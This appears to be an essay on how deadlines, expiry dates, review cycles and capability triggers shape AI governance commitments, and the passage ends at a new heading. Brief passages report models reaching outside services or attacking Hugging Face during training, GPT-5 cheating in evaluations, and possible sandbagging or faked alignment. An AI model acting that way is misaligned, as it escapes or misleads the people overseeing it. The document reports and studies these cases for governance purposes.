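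An expiry date is also a deadline for renegotiation, because the whole agreement ends if the parties don't renew it. This can help parties who dislike the current terms, as it helped the non-nuclear countries before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's extension in 1995. A party that wants changes at a review has less leverage, because the agreement continues by default.

### Insurance against surprises

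Governments usually put end dates on their promises, even though a promise without one may seem the most believable. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, studied a random sample of 234 international agreements and found that the typical one has a limited duration. Just over half of the environmental agreements had an end date, as did more than 80 percent of the economic ones.

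Koremenos argues that governments limit how long agreements last as insurance against events that none of them controls and that change what each gets from the deal. A government that expects such surprises may refuse to sign anything permanent. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) predicted that limited terms would be more common when governments face more uncertainty and when they are more averse to risk, and less common when such terms are more burdensome. These predictions held up well in a statistical test on a random sample of agreements.

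A small example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 to each of two governments. Later, an unexpected change will shift the benefits by an amount d, so that one government gets 5 + d and the other 5 − d, and neither knows beforehand which it will be. To represent dislike of risk, let each government value a payoff at its square root, so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. A permanent agreement is then worth as much to each as a certain payoff of

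((√(5 + d) + √(5 − d)) / 2)²

If the agreement expires when the change happens, the two sides can return to an even split, and each gets 5 minus the cost of renegotiating. With a large shift (d = 4), the permanent agreement is worth only 4, so an expiry date is better as long as renegotiating costs each side less than 1. With a small shift (d = 1), the permanent agreement is worth about 4.95, so an expiry date is better only if renegotiating costs each side less than about 0.05.

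Koremenos (2019) argues that, under common conditions, a limited term is what makes a commitment credible. This makes sense if governments are more likely to keep a promise they can soon renegotiate than one that has become permanently unfavorable to them. A limited term may also make the first agreement easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that governments bargain harder over terms they expect to last a long time, because a better deal is then worth a longer wait.

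Uncertainty is probably only part of the explanation. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal and institutional setting in which governments negotiate also matters a good deal. But AI fits Koremenos's conditions unusually well, because no government knows what the technology will do in five years or which countries will lead in it.

The insurance works only if the parties manage to renegotiate. In the example with the large shift, suppose that renegotiating lowers each government's payoff by 0.5 and that both get nothing if it fails. A 6 percent chance of failure is then enough to make the permanent agreement the better choice.

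### New START runs out

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It had taken effect on February 5, 2011, and limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments agreed to use in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed.

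The United States and Russia did not use New START's five-year extension to write a successor. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty a year later, but promised to keep to its limits. In September 2025 it offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but apparently never answered the offer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

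In January 2026 Trump said of New START, "If it expires, it expires" (Sasipornkarn (2026), in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). It expired on February 5, leaving the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on deploying strategic nuclear weapons (Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Hours later Trump called for a new treaty. The next day Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told diplomats in Geneva that a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL (2026)). Arms control advocates warned that the lapse could speed up an arms race that now includes China.

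Half of Koremenos's account fits these events. Circumstances had changed since 2010, and the end date released the United States from a deal that its officials considered outdated. But the two governments had not renegotiated the treaty by the time it expired. The deadline was hard in that they could not extend the treaty again, yet at least one of them did not think it had much to lose. The treaty was also worth less by then, because Russia had stopped exchanging data and may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

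A permanent treaty might not have survived either. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. But withdrawal at least requires a government to give notice and defend its reasons. New START ended through inaction, which seems the main danger of putting an expiry date on limits for AI. A government or company that opposed the limits could let them expire without arguing against them.

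### Three sets of AI promises

Three early commitments on AI in 2023 and 2024 handled time in quite different ways.

| Commitment | Due | Meant to last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, July 2023 | No date | Until regulation covers the same issues | Companies kept them unevenly |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Within set numbers of days | No end date | Agencies reported meeting the dates, and the next president revoked the order |
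| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Paris summit, February 2025 | No end date | Nine of 16 companies published a full framework on time |

Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made the White House pledges, and nine more joined over the following year. They promised, for example, to test their models before release, to protect model weights from theft and to help users recognize AI-generated content. The pledges had no completion dates. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* states that the companies intended the pledges to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force.

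This means the pledges expire after an event instead of on a date. That is sensible in principle because it avoids a gap between the promise and the law, but nobody has the job of deciding whether the event has happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, and the EU's AI Act both overlap with several of the pledges, so a company could argue that they have replaced the pledges or that they have not. An Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, carried as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), pointed out that the pledges also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

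In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies using their public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. The commitments had no due dates, so nobody could call a company late, and a company with nothing to show could always say it was working on them.

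President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks for the first year, many of them due within 90, 180 or 270 days. The Commerce Department, for instance, had 90 days to start requiring developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to publish guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, and did so on the last day, July 26, 2024.

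After a year, the White House announced that agencies had completed every task on schedule. The government was assessing its own work, and some of the results were never made public. Even so, few deadlines in AI policy have such a good record. The tasks were easier to finish on time than a treaty because most were reports, guidelines or pilot programs that an agency could complete without anyone else's consent. The officials responsible also answered to the president who had set the dates.

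The order lasted 448 days. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, and three days later told officials to identify actions taken under it that they should suspend or cancel. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. The published guidance was more durable because companies could keep using it without the order. A change of government can therefore end a commitment that has no written expiry date. Officials had met their deadlines but had put little of the work into a form that the next administration would find hard to undo.

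### Who published before Paris

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The frameworks had to focus on severe risks. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds.

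The summit took place in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. The 16 companies divide as follows:

| What the company did | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by the end of the summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft by then and the final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

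The last two rows rely on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists two documents separately from the rest, IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's framework for on-device AI. Four more companies joined the commitments later. Of these, Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks and 01.AI and Minimax have not, which brings the total to 12 of 20 companies.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, was stricter. A week after the summit, it found that most of the signatories had not kept every part of the promise, including Meta, even though Meta had published on time (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)).

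The promise had less effect than the nine names suggest, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks before they made it. But it probably prompted the others to publish. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks between February 3 and the end of the summit, and xAI published a draft. The companies had had almost nine months, yet six of the ten documents came in the last nine days. This is a clear deadline effect, although missing the date carried no penalty. The companies may have expected some embarrassment in front of ministers and journalists in Paris if they missed it. That was evidently not enough to make every company publish, since Mistral, which has its headquarters in Paris, had published nothing.

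### How full the frameworks were

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 published frameworks with normal practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. It scored the frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "may consider".

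Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best answer on each criterion would have scored 51 percent, so most companies could have written a much fuller document by borrowing from the others. All 12 frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept, and almost none described how to look for unidentified risks.

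These scores need careful reading because they measure what a company wrote, and its practices may be better or worse. Another rating, which covered more than the frameworks, put Google well ahead of Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. SaferAI also helped write the third-placed framework, from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates.

The Seoul text required companies to publish a framework and left its content largely to them, which is a simpler explanation for the thin documents than the rush before Paris. The five full frameworks published in the final days averaged 18 percent, and the four earlier ones averaged 24 percent, but this difference is weak evidence that haste mattered. The early group includes Anthropic and OpenAI, which had thought about such policies for longer and had revised theirs by the time of the scoring. Naver also published months before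 the summit and scored only 10 percent.

### Rules that companies can rewrite

The Seoul commitments allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why, but some did not. xAI's draft had specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the final version dropped them. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, which xAI had released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The final version also replaced a commitment to outside testing of safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" give vetted testers more information. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes, so outsiders could not tell whether xAI had learned something or wanted more freedom.

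Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause developing a model if it could not keep the risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 and explained its policy changes at length. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

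The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company cannot commit to doing the latter on its own. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has the lead. It may also pause in other cases.

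Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because if a careful developer stops, a less careful one may take the lead. But the new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise had no exception for what competitors do. The policy also makes the pause depend on facts about other companies that outsiders can rarely check and that Anthropic admits it will often not know.

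In return, the policy requires more regular reporting. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it finds that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

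An earlier version set a stricter timetable, requiring Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round three days late and reported that the delay had made the evaluations better. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid what Anthropic (2026) calls "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", meaning hurried attempts to find out what a model can do. This is a plausible case of a deadline harming quality, but Anthropic was judging its own delay, and the longer interval also left more time for a new ability to go unnoticed.

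Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its models, Astra, came near the "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had set that threshold under less pressure, and experience with a real model might well have improved it. A company under commercial pressure might also find good reasons to move a limit just as the limit is about to constrain it. A review scheduled in advance attracts less suspicion because its timing does not depend on which model is waiting for release.

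Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. A company's own framework is therefore unlikely to become outdated through neglect. The greater risk is that the company can change it at any time, and each change may be small enough that few people notice.

### Review duties in law

Legislators can seldom revise a law in a few months, so they have built review dates into the main AI laws.

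The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that. The Commission can change the high-risk list on its own, within limits, but a new ban needs new legislation. Its power to change the list runs for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under the same rule, the New START treaty would have continued past February 2026 unless the United States or Russia had objected.

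Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must assess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months. With some exceptions, they must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it signed the code in 2025 and so must now give the AI Office one.

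California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would have covered xAI's unexplained changes. From 2027, a state agency must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including which models it covers. The existing definitions stay in force unless the legislature changes them.

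New York's RAISE Act has similar duties for large developers and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, goes further and is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

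| Rule | Who reviews | What they review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Lists of bans and high-risk uses | Every year |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The whole Act | By August 2029, then every four years |
| EU code of practice | The company | Its own framework | At least every 12 months |
| California SB 53 | The company | Its own framework | At least once a year |
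| California SB 53 | A state agency | Which models and companies the law covers | Every year from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | The company | Its own framework | Every year from 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors | The company | Every year from 2028 |

In several of these rows a company reviews itself, which is better than no review but gives outsiders little reason to trust the result. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, a penalty the Seoul promise lacked. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine also gives companies a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate, for example by promising to "consider" a pause instead of promising to make one. The Illinois audits could reduce this problem if the auditors assess both how well a framework works and whether the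 company followed it.

OpenAI responded to the new laws with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the models that fall under the California and EU rules. The company expects to update it as its own processes and those rules change. Legal reviews may therefore have an effect even before any legislature acts, because they give companies a date on which somebody will read what they have written.

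A required review can still miss an important problem. The AI Act's ban on nudifier apps came from a scandal and the postponement bill, not from the yearly review of banned practices. A yearly review may also fall just before the event that exposes a gap in the rule.

### Pauses with and without an end date

A pause in AI development is a short commitment, so how it ends matters even more. It can end on a set date or when developers have met a condition.

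The best-known proposal, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on March 22, 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Developers were to use the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no major lab announced a pause in response. Every lab had a reason to wait for the others. The letter also asked governments to step in if the labs would not act quickly, but this request had no effect either.

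Six months was more a round number than an estimate of how long the protocols would take. If the labs had agreed to pause, the minimum period would have ended on September 22, 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on September 19. When training could resume, the labs would have had little more than this one company's framework, written without an agreed standard or an outside auditor. They might have worked faster during a real pause, but the later history of the frameworks suggests that six months would not have been enough.

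OpenAI did pause twice in 2026, though more narrowly. In July, during a safety test, its models had carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company also had early evidence that Astra might have reached its critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had slowed down to "take the time necessary" to meet its own safety standards. It said the slowdown included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model improves through trial and reward.

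OpenAI's two-week training pause seems to have depended on a condition rather than a fixed end date. By the time OpenAI described it publicly on August 18, some of the work had resumed, but its largest planned run was still on hold, according to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Many other jobs also stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to upgraded environments (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). The two weeks applied to only one part of the work, and the rest had no announced end.

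The second pause came a month later, when OpenAI suspended the training of its most advanced models after experimental models had reached outside services through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on October 1 after 11 days. OpenAI had first tightened security controls and banned internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Like the first pause, this one ended when the work was finished rather than on a set date.

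For a fault that a company knows how to fix, a condition is clearly better than a fixed date, which would have come too early if the repairs had taken longer and too late if they had gone faster. But OpenAI both set the condition and decided when it had met it. Liu describes readers asking what evidence outsiders would see, and some suspected that a safety pause could become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. An outsider can easily check whether six months have passed, but not whether a company's monitoring is good enough.

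The August changes also included a much shorter deadline, which may be the more useful part. OpenAI's monitoring system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Most deadlines that governments have set for AI let development continue if nobody reaches a decision in time, whereas this one stops it, so staff who want to continue have to find the evidence quickly. OpenAI expects the monitoring to need about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches. The deadline also depends on the system detecting the problem.

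## How timelines can follow AI capability

If AI capability doubles every d months, a delay of T months lets it grow by a factor of

2^(T/d)

Time horizons give a rough idea of how large this effect can be. The table shows how much they would grow during some delays from recent negotiations, using doubling times of seven months (estimated by Bloom and colleagues in 2025) and 3.6 months (reported by Kinniment and colleagues in 2026).

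| Delay | Length | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the EU law that postponed the high-risk rules | 8 months | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| The extra year for the pandemic agreement | 12 months | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| The EU's postponement for hiring software and other listed uses | 16 months | 22-fold | 5-fold |
| The new period for talks on autonomous weapons | About 2 years | 100-fold | 11-fold |

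The same formula shows how often governments would have to review a rule. To keep growth between reviews below a factor of k, they need a review every

d × log2(k) months

If negotiators let time horizons quadruple between reviews, they need a review every 7.2 months at the faster rate and every 14 months at the slower one. A yearly review, like the EU's check of its lists of banned and high-risk uses, allows tenfold growth at the faster rate.

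A time horizon on software tasks does not measure risk, and a model with ten times the horizon is not ten times as dangerous. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal steps, so nobody can really say how much better one model is than another. Danger could also arrive suddenly. Increasing the horizon from 5 hours to 20 might help a hacker very little, while increasing it from 20 to 25 might be enough to complete an attack. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers, and cautioned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. The formula mostly shows how outdated the evidence behind a rule may be.

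The doubling time also changes. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier METR update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, up from threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but this had not happened by November 2026. A government that chose a 14-month review cycle based on a seven-month doubling time would have expected fourfold growth between reviews. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, growth would be nearly 15-fold.

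Changing a rule also takes time after the review. If that takes L months and reviews come every R months, the evidence behind a rule can be R + L months old before a new rule replaces it. To keep growth below k, the longest possible interval is therefore

R = d × log2(k) − L

The EU took 250 days, or 8.2 months, to turn its postponement from a proposal into law. At the faster rate, time horizons grow almost fivefold in that time, so no review cycle could keep growth below fourfold if every change needed ordinary legislation. At the slower rate, the EU would have to start a review about every six months to stay below that limit.

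### Fixed reviews

This example uses invented numbers to compare the ways of setting a timetable. Suppose governments want companies to have special safeguards in place before models can carry out long cyberattacks without help. The best models have a time horizon of 10 hours on a set of security tasks, and experts think models will become dangerous at 80 hours. Companies need six months to build the safeguards. Models will reach 80 hours in 11 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or in 21 months if they double every seven, and the governments don't know which to expect.

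They have to order the safeguards well before 80 hours, because models keep improving while companies prepare. If H is the dangerous level and L the number of months that preparation takes, the warning level is

H / 2^(L/d)

With the faster doubling time, this is about 25 hours.

Now suppose the governments meet every 7.2 months and order the safeguards at the first meeting after models pass 25 hours. If progress is fast, models have reached 40 hours by the first meeting, and the duty begins in month 13, more than two months after models became dangerous. If progress is slow, the governments wait until the second meeting, and the duty begins in month 20, just in time.

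In this design, a technical body would usually report the measurements and governments would decide what to do. If the governments cannot agree, the existing rules continue without safeguards, so a government that dislikes the duty can stall. A company can also release a model just after a meeting, seven months before the next one.

Reviews let rule-makers respond to evidence they did not expect when they wrote the rule. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favors making policy "openly and repeatedly", with safeguards now and stronger rules as capabilities grow. A large developer can take part in every round, but many governments cannot. A small foreign ministry may have one person covering AI and several other subjects, and that person could hardly prepare a considered position every seven months. Small states might accept whatever the larger ones drafted. Regulators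 would have a similar problem, because the people best able to revise a rule are often the ones enforcing it.

Governments could reduce this burden by limiting most reviews to a few numbers and sharing the technical staff who prepare them. They should probably also let rules stay in force between reviews without needing renewal, although Koremenos sees expiry dates as a form of insurance. If each renewal had a 6 percent chance of failing, a rule that needed five renewals in three years would have a 27 percent chance of lapsing.

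### If-then commitments

Governments can also decide in advance what will happen when a model reaches a certain capability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay releasing or developing the model until it does.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model's ability to advise someone without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store its weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If the developer cannot do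 this, it should not release the model or even keep it.

Such a commitment can make agreement easier because the parties do not have to share a forecast. Suppose a duty would impose a burden of 10 on a country's companies, and its government sees only a 10 percent chance that models will reach the trigger while the treaty lasts. The expected burden is then 1, so that government can sign. Another government that puts the chance at 90 percent can sign the same text because it expects to get most of the protection it wants. In Simsek and Yildiz's model, by contrast, different expectations about the future keep the parties from settling.

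In the cyberattack example, the governments could make 25 hours the trigger and then give companies six months. The duty would begin in month 11 if progress is fast, just as models become dangerous, and in month 15 if progress is slow, almost six months before they do. This works better than fixed reviews when progress is fast, but only if the tests are accurate. The duty also doesn't begin if nobody runs a convincing test, and in most existing commitments the developer does much of the testing and decides what the results mean.

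### Can anyone trust the trigger?

Directly testing whether novices can make a weapon would be dangerous and slow. The Carnegie piece describes several substitutes, such as laboratory work with harmless materials, and experiments in which a human expert plays the part of the AI to find out where advice helps most. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails these is probably far from the trigger, but passing them does not show that it could guide someone through the real work. A careful commitment therefore leaves a buffer by starting the duty when tests suggest the capability is near.

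The buffer may have to be very large. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months takes 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. A trigger at 25 hours would have fallen well inside the interval, so a developer and a regulator could have defended opposite conclusions about whether the model had reached it.

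Harder tasks, which METR has since introduced, can narrow the range but are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is little for a large AI company but a lot for a small regulator. At the current pace of progress, the tasks would also soon be too easy for new models.

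Outside testers also depend on the companies they test. METR was more confident in its evaluation of GPT-5 partly because OpenAI had answered a checklist of its questions, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Models can also distort results. Automated monitoring caught GPT-5 cheating many times in the same evaluation, though the monitoring also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

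METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a clearer example of the difficulty. METR had unusually good access to the company and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help competitors, which is plausible. METR could at least disclose the cuts and say which conclusions depended on the removed evidence. Still, a government could not easily base a legal duty on evidence it was not allowed to see.

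In the cyberattack example, if weak testing shows only half of a model's true time horizon, the trigger comes one doubling late. The delay is the same whether the cause is a hurried tester, a model that holds back or a company that did not try hard. If progress is fast, the duty then begins in month 14, when models' true time horizon has reached 160 hours.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting of scientists in Beijing, called for developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, and for governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. By default, a company with poor evidence could not go ahead. But according to the Carnegie piece, it is unlikely that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so regulators would have to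 decide how much evidence is enough. They could also limit each approval to one model for a limited time, since better tools can extend what a model can do after its release.

### Triggers in practice

In the Carnegie piece, written in September 2024, Karnofsky thought that regulations based on well-tested commitments might be possible in about two years. Companies did test some of their commitments in that time, though perhaps not in the ways he had hoped. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky supported Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, and now considers the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of the core goals. He had already suggested in 2024 that companies might include escape clauses in case a less careful competitor came close to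 overtaking them.

OpenAI acted on a capability trigger when it required stronger safeguards for the release of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's policy in 2024, a model that was still at the critical level after safeguards could not be developed further. Astra's case does not clearly conflict with that rule, because the rule took safeguards into account, but OpenAI was already rewriting its framework when it announced this result.

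*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests a way to notice when people have quietly changed their conditions for a pause. It considers triggers that somebody might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or pretending to be aligned, and argues that models have already met or nearly met them, so companies should pause. That conclusion is a bit hasty, because we may have learned since 2020 that some of these signs matter less than they seemed to. The exercise is still useful because anyone who wants to relax an old trigger has to say what they learned.

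In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something broader, which was for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposed measure is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends for comparing developers. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

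(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Researchers can calculate perplexity for every model without human volunteers.

Models can improve a lot without any change in perplexity, because developers also train them after they have learned to predict text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that openly available models with the same perplexity gained capability about half as fast as the best such models did overall. If the same were true of time horizons, a cap on perplexity would lengthen a 3.6-month doubling time only to about seven months. Ivanov doubts that the estimate transfers reliably to the leading companies' models, particularly if a cap pushed them to put all their effort into other methods. The proposal also lacks most of what a working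 trigger needs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke it.

A trigger can also be an ordinary event, such as the end of a training run. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before they use it for their own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying a stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Outsiders can check whether a training run has ended more easily than they can check whether a model has a given capability, though a company could try to avoid the wait by calling a new model an update.

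A waiting period may have only a modest effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on one forecasting model, but the reasoning seems right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In the review formula, slower growth means a larger d, and if d doubles, governments can wait twice as long between reviews.

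### Letting a smaller body change the numbers

A trigger written today may turn out to be set at the wrong level. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a procedure for correcting its schedules without a new treaty. Panels of experts assess the science and the available technology at least every four years. The member countries can then "adjust" how quickly they must phase out chemicals that the treaty already covers. They try to agree by consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The change binds every member without ratification.

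The members used this power soon after the treaty began. The original text required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. In 1990 the members decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which countries have to ratify, unlike an adjustment. The members adopted both adjustments and an amendment at their 1990 meeting in London. The adjustments took effect about eight months later, in March 1991, and the amendment took more than two years, until August 1992.

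Even the faster procedure would be slow for AI. Countries must receive a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting, and it normally takes effect six months after they receive notice of the decision. At the current rate, time horizons would grow at least tenfold over that year. The ozone negotiators also had an easier subject, because a ton of a given CFC stays the same from year to year, while a score on a security test can mean something quite different after two years.

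The EU's AI Act has a quicker procedure for updating a threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission can change that number as technology develops, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend to six. Developers calculate and report their own compute, and the number stays the same unless the Commission decides to change it.

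A fixed compute threshold gradually stops matching the level of capability it was meant to capture. If developers needed a third as much compute each year for the same result, after two years they could train a model as capable as one at the threshold with about 10^24 operations, roughly a ninth of the threshold. A developer can also stay under the limit by improving a model after its main training, depending on what counts toward the total. So the Commission needs to update the threshold even if the original number was right. It could also raise the number too far after lobbying, and legislators would have only three months to notice.

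In the cyberattack example, suppose experts discover in month 3 that attackers with better tools can do damage with a 40-hour model. A delegated body lowers the trigger from 25 hours to 12.5, and the change takes effect in month 6 after a three-month wait for objections. Models have already passed the new trigger by then, so companies get their six months to prepare and the duty begins in month 12. If progress is slow, this is early enough, because models reach 40 hours in month 14. Under the old trigger, the duty would have begun in month 15. If progress is fast, the change doesn't help, because the old trigger would have started the duty in month 11 anyway, four months after models became dangerous. The body could help in the fast case only by shortening the preparation time, which companies would probably resist much harder than a change to the trigger.

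Delegation works best, then, for correcting numbers while there is some time left. Governments are also more likely to accept it if the body cannot create new duties, just as the ozone treaty's members kept the power to add new chemicals for themselves.

### Adding a latest date

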